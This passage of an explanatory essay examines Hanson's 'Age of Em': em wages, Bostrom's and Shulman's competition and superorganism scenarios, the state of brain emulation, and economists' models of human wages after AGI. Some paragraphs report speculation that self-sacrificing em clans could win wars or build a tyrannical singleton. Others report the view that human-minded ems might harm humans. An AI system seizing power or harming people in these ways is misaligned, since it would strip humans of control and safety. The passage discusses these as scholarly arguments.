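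Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson put the figure at 63 per cent from the same particulars and attributed half of that to Caplan's taking ems to be literally robot-like. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan as saying that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers that. Caplan is right that there is no such theory, so Hanson's portrait of the typical em is much less certain than his argument about wages.

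### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, co-author of the emulation roadmap, imagined an outcome worse than docility, in which uploads save money by hiring specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals would gradually displace the uploads who kept all their faculties, until there might be no complete minds left. If none of the remaining parts were conscious, the economy could be very rich without anyone benefiting from it.

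In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive, high-intensity work. Art, games, friendship and parenthood disappear because they no longer help anyone reproduce. He calls minds that still enjoy such things "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing.

Hanson assumes that engineers cannot take minds apart, and he wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once engineers could merge copies or split off partial minds. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario depends on such technology, so it would come after the period Hanson describes. Endless drudgery does not require it and could begin with the first ems.

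Bostrom considered the objection that play has survived natural selection so far. One explanation is that play works like a peacock's tail, a display so burdensome that only the fit can sustain it. He doubted that this would protect play among uploads, because they would not need sex to reproduce and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Such displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own property to outdo each other.

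In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a different reason to expect some play to survive. Breaks make people more productive, apparently whether or not they are motivated. People whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and those who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. This evidence is about unmodified human brains, so it supports Hanson best for the early em era, which is all he claims. It is also a reason to expect only as much play as the work requires.

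Bostrom saw two possible remedies if competition did lead where he feared. Governments could try to prevent ruthlessly competitive minds from arising, but some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves. Governments could instead change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself.

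Arithmetic shows why he thought a single country could not do it. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one spends enough on art and leisure to grow 10 per cent more slowly. By the time the faster economy has doubled 100 times, the slower one has doubled 90 times and is about a thousandth of the size. That takes a century if the faster economy doubles every year, and just over eight years if it doubles every month.

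The smaller country is still far richer than when it started, though. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted, dying out and holding an ever smaller share. He doubts that the smaller group could keep its property forever, and he calls even a peaceful decline a disaster because so many resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to other uses. Someone who trusts property rights and cares only that such lives continue has less reason to want a singleton.

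People could also pay for the art and friendship they value, without any world authority. Bostrom replied that they would risk theft, that their successors might stop valuing such things, and that the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, which each person would rather leave others to pay for. He did not claim that either scenario was likely, but argued that nobody has good grounds to assume the best, and that a singleton would be necessary if the default were as bad as he described.

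### Clans that sacrifice their members

A singleton might be easier to build with ems. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He argued that such groups would be much more productive than ordinary ems. Their members would willingly work as spurs, copied when they were at their best each day. He thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest, whereas ems who cared mainly about themselves would try to escape.

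Deleting copies after a short period would also keep their loyalties stable, because they would have little time to develop aims of their own. Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts dying for her country. At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

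Shulman gives the example of a war in which either power can destroy the other with a first strike, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Attacking would be a catastrophe for ems who care about their own survival, but for a superorganism the losses would be much like an ordinary day's deletions, and it could replace them using new hardware built from the spoils.

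The same loyalty could also let two superorganisms that distrust each other keep the peace. They could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would keep them from carrying military secrets home. Shulman thought superorganisms could build a singleton this way. It might end the kind of competition Bostrom feared, or become a permanent tyranny with a loyal copy watching every citizen. He suggested choosing and testing the earliest ems carefully, so that whatever came to power kept more human values.

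In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that families and small firms share values far more closely than nations do, because keeping values aligned is harder in a large group. A clan that worked only through brief copies of one central em would innovate less. If one copy learned surgery and another learned tax law, nobody could merge them into an em who had learned both. Most of the gains Shulman described are also available without self-sacrifice. Before making a copy, an em can agree on what the copy will own and when it will end, and courts can enforce the agreement.

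Hanson's objection is convincing for ordinary commerce. It is weaker for wars and treaties between powers, where no court has authority over both sides and Shulman's loyal inspectors would be most useful. Even if Hanson is right, copies would still be deleted, whether they accept it out of devotion to their clan or because their contracts require it, so the economy would still favour people who do not mind being deleted.

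### Are ems our descendants?

Hanson calls ems "your descendants" throughout *The Age of Em*, and warns readers who see no point in picturing their descendants' lives to stop reading. Caplan objected that almost everyone would take the word to mean biological humans, and thought a neutral author would have given them half the book. Hanson answered that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre because, by Hanson's own account, humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how many children they would have and what would happen to their politics and religion.

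The case for Hanson's usage is that an em remembers a human childhood and has a human's skills and attachments. An em copied from a woman of forty starts out more like her than any of her children are. Hanson expects ems to reject many of our values, but he thinks the people of each era would have shocked their ancestors just as much. Caplan thinks people have changed much less, and says he finds Shakespeare's characters as believable as those in modern fiction. But if human nature is that constant, a copied human should have it too, so Caplan needs another reason to deny that ems are our descendants. His two reasons are that employers would select the least human people to copy and that ems would not be conscious.

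Hanson's description of ems as descendants has a difficulty that Caplan does not raise. Human family trees merge because every child has two parents, so after enough generations a large population can share an ancestor. Ems reproduce by exact copying, so their clans never merge. If the ems come from 1,000 originals, they are literally the successors of only those 1,000 people, however long the era lasts. Hanson himself counted this way in 1994, when he warned people who would not be copied that their lineage would be marginalized. For nearly everyone, then, ems can be descendants only in the sense that they carry on the species or its culture.

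The psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubted that emulated minds, or ems, would stay very human. In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces its staff, inventor and chief executive with machines. Later, its shareholders are banks run by algorithms, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change raises profits, but by the end the company does nothing that anybody wants. Alexander took the idea of this "Ascended Economy" from his reading of the writer Nick Land, and he saw the em economy as an early stage of it.

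Alexander expected employers to adjust em minds. Even Hanson's limited tweaks would allow a stimulant that acts on one part of the brain and has no bodily side effects, since an em has no body. Worse, employers might control their workers' reward centres, so that an em could neither have nor want a thought about anything but the job. Alexander considered this more abject than slavery. Hanson replied that people today admire workaholics, and that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the sort of person an em economy would copy many times with little change. This answers the charge that hard work makes a mind less human, but not the objection to employers controlling what an em enjoys, unless such control would also make her a worse worker.

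Whether humans would lose influence to ems depends partly on whether ems count as human. Caplan calls it a great outcome if docile ems do all the work and humans own everything, because humans are rich and safe and he thinks the ems feel nothing. In his view, humans have lost no influence. But if ems are our descendants, most of our descendants are slaves, and a few billion owners hold all the influence that the rest have lost. If free ems with ordinary human feelings instead came to own nearly everything, Hanson would describe this as one human generation handing the world to the next, while Caplan would describe it as humans losing most of their share of the world to software.

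Bostrom says it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He asks instead whether anyone is conscious and living a worthwhile life. By that test, free ems might be perfectly good successors, while a few billion humans living on their investments could be a small surviving niche in an otherwise wasted world.

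## Would other machine minds fill the population instead?

An employer will copy the best contract lawyer only if there is no cheaper way to get contracts drafted. If an AI program that isn't based on a scanned brain can do the job for less than the cost of an em's hardware, the lawyer's clan of copies never forms. Wages would still collapse, but the programs that replaced human workers would have no memories of being human.

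The em scenario requires emulation to arrive while other AI still falls well short of human ability, and that gap to last. Hanson expects the em economy to double many times before human-level software appears. A 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor listed this long head start among the most uncertain assumptions in Hanson's book, and put the scenario's likelihood at much less than 50 per cent.

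### Two to four centuries

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and came to distrust his colleagues' forecasts. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) recounts that for five decades, researchers who volunteered public predictions had put human-level AI about thirty years away. He instead asked experienced researchers he met how far their own subfield had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He expected the technologies for emulation within about one century, which would leave ems at least a hundred years without serious competition.

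Hanson had a second reason to expect slow progress. Computers had improved exponentially for decades, yet machines had taken over human jobs at a modest and fairly constant rate. His explanation was that jobs differ enormously in how much computing they need, so each big improvement in hardware lets machines take over only a few more.

The poll was small and informal, and the extrapolation works only if the pace stays constant, which can now be tested. Between 2016 and 2026, a typical subfield moving at Hanson's rate should have covered another 2.5 to 5 per cent of the distance. Language models now write software, produce mathematical proofs and carry out well-defined research tasks, including some in AI research, though people still choose the questions and often have to step in on long tasks. Anyone working on language or programming would find it hard to describe that as a decade of steady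 progress that covered only 5 per cent of the distance. Hanson's figure is best read as a record of how AI researchers saw their field before these systems existed.

### From wiring map to working brain

Hanson's other date, for emulation, has held up better. Neuroscientists have made real progress, mostly in drawing connectomes, which are maps of how neurons connect and through which synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten connectomes for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and fully proofread ones for the adult fruit fly, which has well over 100,000. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic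 millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Experts have fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Even at the lower rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense is human labour. Reviewers of one human sample spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron, according to Binder (2026) in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people.

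AI is already removing this obstacle. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that better software had cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

An emulation would need more than a complete map. Electron microscopes show where two neurons meet, but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how one affects the other. Researchers have had the worm's connectome for nearly forty years and still cannot emulate the worm. Recordings from living brains could supply some of the missing data, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain, about half of the worm's nervous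 system and around 1 per cent of a mouse's brain.

Brain models' inability to learn is a more serious problem for an emulation economy. Binder points out that most models hold the strength of every synapse fixed, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but cannot form a memory. An emulated contract lawyer with fixed synapses would forget the client's instructions before she finished the draft, and nobody could train her once and sell a million copies. Learning rules that were only nearly right might also be dangerous. Drugs, hormones and lost sleep all affect the machinery that changes synapses, so Binder thinks a slightly wrong emulation could well be "effectively drunk or insane".

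### The fly that walked

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming itself and looking for food. The company said an emulated brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses controlled the fly, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal", Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reported.

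People who work on emulation objected quickly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) explains that the walking and grooming were routines programmed into the virtual body, and that the brain model only switched them on. The glowing neural activity shown beside the fly came from a second model, which represents the visual system of a generic fly rather than an individual one.

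Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues then ran a control experiment in which they connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination with deep reinforcement learning. It walked too, so a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that the model of its brain is accurate. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected in this way might do the same, and that Eon had published too little for anyone to tell whether its model was better than random. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, conceded in the same article that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

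The Carboncopies Foundation proposes harder tests, such as whether the model has the same internal compass as a living fly and whether it carries one individual's memories. An em economy would need a human model that passed the memory test, since employers would be paying for a particular person's skills.

Human brain emulation is probably decades away at present levels of effort. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons, whom Binder quotes, guesses that if such a project succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s and a first human one in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The researcher Anders Sandberg's median estimate is 2064,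 according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* All these dates fit Hanson's "within roughly a century". But fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, while AI gets hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Could ems win the work back?

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a blog post written after the book, Hanson responds to readers who think AI will arrive before ems. He argues that old technologies survive when their uses are varied. People still walk, build with wood and wear wool. Mental work and the software that does it are also extremely varied, so he would expect brains to keep many jobs for a long time if they were not stuck in biological hardware that hardly improves. Ems would avoid that handicap by running on the same computers as other software, and once they were much cheaper than humans, they would take back many jobs that humans had lost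 to machines.

He thought his book would remain relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income. He first put the chance that it would be a useful guide at at least 5 per cent, then raised his estimate to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds. He allowed that AI might quickly displace humans or ems if one team discovered a few key insights and built a system better than everyone else's at nearly everything, but he called that scenario "pretty crazy".

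The problem with this argument is that an em may need far more of the same computers than other machine minds do. Binder estimates that one em would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to the H100, a standard AI processor, mostly because the state of some 170 trillion synapses has to fit in memory. At his central figure of 20,000 chips and $2 per chip per hour, an em costs $40,000 an hour to run. It could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior human professional costs about $200 an hour, and a language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents.

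If the price of computing halves every two years, an em that costs $40,000 an hour will match the $200-an-hour professional after about 15 years and reach the dollar an hour of the earlier examples after about 30. But AI systems running on the same chips get cheaper at the same rate, so falling prices help ems compete with humans, not with AI.

Early ems would also be slower than the kilo-ems of Hanson's cities, which run at a thousand times human speed. Binder calculates that even at a hundred times human speed, the chips would have about a microsecond for each step of the simulation, roughly the time one message takes to cross the network and return.

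These costs assume a detailed simulation of each neuron. Binder cites an estimate that the brain's useful mental work might need only about a thousandth as much computing, so somebody might train a smaller network to imitate an em. He doubts the imitation would stay faithful over months or years of a person's life. A company willing to accept an approximate imitation could probably buy a purpose-built AI for less.

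Hanson's later remarks are more guarded than his 80 per cent figure. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expects a jump to much faster growth in the next few centuries, with AI as the most likely cause, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". The topics listed for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include "achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". That heading is not a forecast in his own words, but if it reflects his view, he no longer expects the century-long head start. His talks in 2026 show that he has not dropped the scenario.

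### Three orders of arrival

If emulation came first, nearly all the machine minds doing human-level work would at first be copied from human brains. Their share would fall as other AI caught up. For emulation to come first now, AI progress would have to stall for decades, or governments would have to halt it worldwide while letting neuroscience continue.

Research on emulation might also speed up other kinds of AI, making ems less likely to arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would mostly give useful techniques to developers of other AI. Binder thinks the effect is tiny, and estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. He is probably right that it is small, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI, but on either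 view the effect does not help ems arrive first.

If AI comes first and emulation follows years later, human-derived minds would be a tiny fraction of machine minds. The chips that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. If each running copy counts as a mind and ems got half of all AI chips, fewer than one machine mind in a thousand would be human-derived. If ems got 1 per cent of the chips, fewer than one in 100,000 would be. One per cent of the chips that Binder expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 50 ems.

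Millions of ems might still exist eventually, because people could want them for reasons other than wages. Someone might want to outlive her body, or to keep a dead colleague's judgement available. Eon's stated aim, quoted in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, is "brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence". Somebody would have to pay for such ems' hardware, much as retired people need a pension.

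The two technologies could also arrive close together, with AI doing the neuroscience. Binder estimates that learning the rules by which neurons change would then take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a dish need 1 to 3 months to mature before each round of experiments. Testing the method on a mouse would take another 2 to 4 months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain 2 to 4 more. The whole process could conceivably take six months if simulations replace most of the experiments and everything works the first time, but Binder thinks it could easily take more than a year.

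The share of human-derived minds would then depend on how far AI advanced in the meantime. If it stopped near human ability while making ems cheap, Hanson's point about the variety of mental work would apply, and ems might well earn his 10 per cent of world income or more. If AI kept improving, ems would end up with the same tiny share as if they had arrived years later. Binder thinks AI progress is unlikely to stop at just the level that makes emulation possible. He expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so on present evidence AI coming first is by far the most likely order.

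### What depends on being copied from a human

Much of the economics, including the fall in wages and the faster growth, applies to any cheap worker that exists as a file, as Hanson said in a talk on the book. Work would also be concentrated, and could be even more so if a few AI models did the work that Hanson divides among a thousand clans.

Hanson's case for lasting human influence depends much more on where the new minds come from. In *Human Legacies*, he compares changing the distant future to standing in a river and trying to affect somebody miles downstream, where splashes and rocks make no difference. He argues that, in the history of life, offspring have been the reliable way to influence the distant future, because the world adjusts to fit whatever already fills it. An em gives this kind of influence to the person it was copied from and, to some extent, to her parents and grandparents.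 If all ems were copied from a thousand people, though, very few families would have it.

Institutions offer a broader route for influence, because ems could take existing places in firms, professions and cities. An effort made today to improve a court or a university might therefore still matter in their era. Hanson expects ordinary AI to bring a more abrupt change, replacing arrangements designed for humans with ones that resemble large software systems, but he allows that machines might gradually fill the places humans leave. Language models have begun to do this, since they take instructions in plain English and work inside human companies, so the advantage of ems here is probably one of degree.

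The same has happened to the argument from shared values. Hanson told Horgan that ems would inherit the desires evolution gave humans, whereas programmers would write a program's desires into it. But developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing rather than writing its aims line by line. Schons says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that these models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they reproduce some human behaviour without the brain's architecture. In *Welcome to the decade of Em*, Ozyrus (2023) went further and gave software agents built on such models the role Hanson had given ems.

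Because an em's values would come from the same causes as a person's, they would still have a firmer basis than the values of an AI trained to imitate human writing. That is some reason to expect an em's values to hold up in situations no text describes. Binder is unconvinced, because even a perfect em would live in circumstances no human has faced.

Human motives could also make ems more dangerous. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), saw the main threat in the resemblance to humans that Hanson finds reassuring. He argued that humans would stay in charge of politics and business as long as AIs had robot-like minds, but that ems with truly human minds would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met.

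Gratitude and affection towards humans also require minds that can feel them, or at least act as if they did. Hanson's other reason for expecting ems to leave humans in peace is that both would rely on the same institutions. An AI that needed contracts and courts would share that interest, however it was made.

An em differs most clearly from other AI in legal standing. She remembers buying a house, marrying and voting, and a court would have to decide whether she is still the person who did those things. Other AIs have no earlier life, so any rights they had would have to come from new law. If courts accepted the em's claim, she would have her own reasons to defend the laws that protect human property, but she would also have a vote and perhaps a claim to the house. If they rejected it, she would start with no more rights than any other program.

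## What would humans live on?

Most people live on their own wages or a family member's. Ems and other AI would compete with humans for work, and human wages would come to depend on the price of computers.

### How machines raise wages and then cut them

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, because a worker with a better tool produces more. Hanson points out that carriages made horses more useful too, before cars replaced them. His growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, covers both effects. Output *Y* is

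*Y* = *A* *L*^*α* *K*^*β* *M*^*γ*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. If *α* is 0.25, then 1 per cent more labour produces about 0.25 per cent more output. Because the inputs multiply one another, extra computers make workers more valuable. Replacement comes in through the definition of labour,

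*L* = *H* + *U*,

where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do a person's job.

While such machines cost too much, *U* is zero. Competing employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, which is *αY*/*H*, so wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are worth buying, no employer will pay a human more than it costs to use a machine instead. If computers cost *P*, the interest rate is *i* and computer prices fall at rate *δ*, the wage becomes

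*w* = (*i* + *δ*)*P*.

The owner of a machine has to recover the interest on its purchase price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs $100,000, interest is 10 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, or fall by about 35 per cent a year. The owner has to earn about $45,000 a year from the machine, so a human can charge the same for that work. Ten years later, the machine costs about $3,100 and the human's wage is about $1,400 a year.

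Hanson chose cautious values for the rest of the model. Before the machines arrive, output grows 4.3 per cent a year, and since he assumes the population grows 1.5 per cent, wages rise by nearly 3 per cent. Afterwards, output grows 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, and wages for both machines and humans halve every two years.

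Real machines take over jobs a few at a time. In a more detailed version of the model, Hanson ranks all jobs by humans' advantage over computers. Computers do every job below a border that rises over time, and humans do the rest. A human's wage equals the cost of a computer's work multiplied by the human's advantage at the border. In Hanson's example, that advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th, and output per person grows 22 per cent a year. Computers then go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years. Over that time the cost of a computer's work falls to a quarter and the human advantage at the border triples, so wages fall by a quarter while output per person more than doubles.

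Wages could keep rising if humans' advantage grew steeply enough, and without limit, as jobs got harder. That is hard to believe in the case of ems, because they would have every mental skill their originals had.

More plausibly, some customers would insist on a human. Hanson told io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that human servants could become status symbols among the rich. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also expects people who work well with smart machines to get very rich and employ many others as something like personal servants. Hanson's model has output doubling every 27 months. At that rate, if such jobs kept 5 per cent of output for human workers, down from the 25 per cent labour used to get, total human wages would return to their old level in a little over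 five years and keep rising.

That result requires spending on services performed by humans to grow as fast as the whole economy. Ems on subsistence wages could hardly afford a human butler, so most of the customers would be rich humans, and human wages would grow only as fast as those customers' wealth.

The direction of Hanson's results is more trustworthy than the numbers. When he lets technology improve with production experience, reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing the exponent to 0.24 leaves the model with no steady growth rate. He also cited a projection of past trends in which the world economy would jump to doubling every one or two years around 2025, which it has not done.

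### Could wages fall below the cost of food?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, thinks wages would probably fall that low in the long run. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace a human in any job. His argument depends on inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land. Suppose output is proportional to *L*^0.6 *K*^0.3 *W*^0.1, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *W* is land (the exponents are only for illustration). If machines multiply the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages still fall by about 21 per cent, because the amount of land stays the same. To keep wages steady, technology would have to raise productivity by about 26 per cent every time labour and capital grew tenfold.

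Barnett thinks technology might well keep wages from falling for many years, since machines would also do research, but he doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarcity pushes wages down again, as it did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages could not stay below subsistence then, because people who could not buy enough food died and labour became scarcer. Machines would remove that limit, because they can work for any wage that covers their energy, and their owners could outbid farmers for the land.

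Economists often answer that humans would still have a comparative advantage in some job, meaning the one at which they are least bad compared with machines. Barnett accepts this but denies that it protects wages. If a machine costs $1 an hour and cleans ten rooms an hour, cleaning a room will sell for ten cents. A human who cleans one room an hour will then earn ten cents an hour, even if cleaning is the job that suits her best and both she and her employer gain from the arrangement.

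Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He calls the first estimate somewhat low. In both, he allows for customers who prefer human workers and for laws that protect them.

Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He supposes that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that this power keeps growing. Employers will then pay a nurse up to the value of the computing power her work saves. If replacing her takes *α* units, and each unit could produce *A* dollars' worth of something else, that value is *Aα*. Eventually machines do at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or moving goods. They may leave some crafts, hospitality and live performance entirely to humans, but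 a performer who asked for more than *Aα* would also be replaced.

Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo roughly estimates that the world's computers can do about 10^21 operations a second and might eventually do 10^54, while a brain does between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would have thousands to millions of times the computing power of today's computers. If computers reached that eventual limit, brains would account for less than one part in 10^26 of all computing, and their wages for a similarly tiny part of income.

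But Restrepo also concludes that human workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they would earn more in that zone than outside it, moving them there would raise total output, which cannot happen in a market that already uses everyone efficiently. The argument applies only to workers' total earnings, so individual workers could still lose income. If machines take over tasks because of better software rather than more computing power, Restrepo expects these losses to be sudden, with a worker's pay dropping when machines learn the last task that only people with her skill could do.

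The three models disagree because they assume different things are scarce. In Restrepo's main model, only computing power and human skill are scarce, so the value of a unit of computing settles at a positive level, and so do wages. In Hanson's, computers multiply much faster than factories and roads, so each additional computer adds less, and wages fall along with computer prices. In Barnett's, land and energy are also scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee fails if production needs other finite resources, because people in the zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for them. Even then, he says, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would rise. People who own none of those resources could still be worse off.

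Barnett's assumptions are more realistic in the long run, because people need food and somewhere to live, but it is much less clear how soon the long run begins. After discussing Restrepo's paper, one of the two hosts of the podcast *Justified Posteriors* gave a 71 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, while the other would not commit himself.

### Growing rich on a shrinking share

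Low wages would not make humans poor if they could live on income from what they own. Before the first em starts work, humans own every factory, chip and field, either directly or through firms and governments. Ems need hardware, which they must rent or borrow money to buy. Every em who covers her costs is therefore paying an owner, and the owners' income grows as the number of ems grows.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that a person who was never copied "could stop working, yet get richer and richer" if two conditions held. Humans would need to hold similar mixes of assets, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and a large part of em wages would have to go towards repaying loans. Lenders could encourage repayment by refusing credit to any em whose clan included a deliberate defaulter.

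Bostrom, as summarised in *Superintelligence 17*, expects capital to earn all the income in such a world, whereas Hanson expects wages' share of income to rise. Most of this disagreement is about how to classify income. Suppose an em earns $1 and hands nearly all of it to the owner of her hardware. A statistician could count the dollar as wages or, if the same owner also owned the em, as income from capital, but the hardware owner gets the money either way.

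Human owners could still fall behind, because ems and their clans would save and invest too. Suppose total wealth doubles every month, human wealth grows by a factor of 1.8, and humans start with 90 per cent of the total. Each month their share is multiplied by 1.8/2, or 0.9, so after *n* months it is 0.9 × 0.9^*n*.

| Months | Total wealth (start = 1) | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
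| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 64 | 34 | 48% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,157 | 25% |
| 18 | 262,144 | about 39,000 | 14% |
| 24 | about 16.8 million | about 1.3 million | 7% |

In this illustration, humans lose their majority share of the wealth in the sixth month and hold about 7 per cent after two years, by which time they are more than a million times richer. Caplan, writing on Econlib, described the humans in Hanson's scenario as "true rentiers" who hold the lion's share of the wealth, but here that is true only for the first few months. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, the same changes would take 24 years.

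The factor of 1.8 is an assumption, and the outcome is very sensitive to it. With a factor of 1.9, humans would still have 26 per cent after 24 doublings, and with 1.98 they would have 71 per cent.

Ordinary living costs would produce a gap as large as the one in the table only briefly. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that doubles every month, who spends $2,000 at the end of the first month, has $18,000 left, so her wealth has grown by a factor of 1.8. If she keeps spending $2,000 a month, she spends a shrinking fraction of her wealth, and her share of the world's assets levels off at four fifths of what it was. For her share to keep falling, her spending has to rise with her wealth, or she has to earn lower returns than ems do. Lower returns are quite likely if ems found the new companies and a human investor takes a day to read a report that a kilo-em finishes in a minute or two.

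Fast ems would have less reason to save than humans. To a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, a month feels like 83 years, so an investment that doubles in a month earns less than 1 per cent per subjective year. A human would experience the same doubling in only a month. Hanson noted in 1994 that slower people would be much more tempted to save in such an economy. But he also expected competition to favour clans that reinvest, however long the wait feels, and over many doublings those clans would end up with most of the ems' wealth.

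The millionfold gain also depends on what humans want to buy. Food, medicine and furniture should get cheaper to make. But if the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, human wealth after 24 months would buy only about 8 per cent as much land as at the start. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few cities, which would leave cheap land elsewhere, at least until they wanted it for power or raw materials. A human who owns her home and some land around it is protected whether or not land prices rise.

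### People with nothing invested

Many humans could be destitute even if humans were well off on average. io9 quotes Hanson as saying that to survive, most humans would need assets such as stocks, bonds, real estate or patents. Those without such assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and charity from ems might consist mainly of offers to become an em.

With fast growth, a small difference in savings could decide whether someone can live without wages. Suppose that assets double every year, prices stay the same, and a person without wages spends $12,000 at the end of each year. If she starts with $13,000, she has $14,000 after one year, $16,000 after two, and just over $1 million after ten. If she starts with $11,000, she has $10,000 after one year and $8,000 after two, and she cannot pay her bills in the fourth. At today's rates of return, say 5 per cent, she would need $240,000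 rather than $12,000 to avoid running out. An em economy would thus let far more people live on their savings, but it would not help people who have no savings.

*Life after work*, by Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating jobs, argues that even a small amount of capital will probably be enough for a comfortable retirement, and that most families have some in a pension or a house. It concedes that people with negligible capital might lead dreary lives or even starve. Whether a family's capital is enough depends on what it owns. A house in a town whose employers have closed may lose value while shares in chip makers soar, and a family with a mortgage on that house could end up owing more than it owns.

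### Preparing before wages fall

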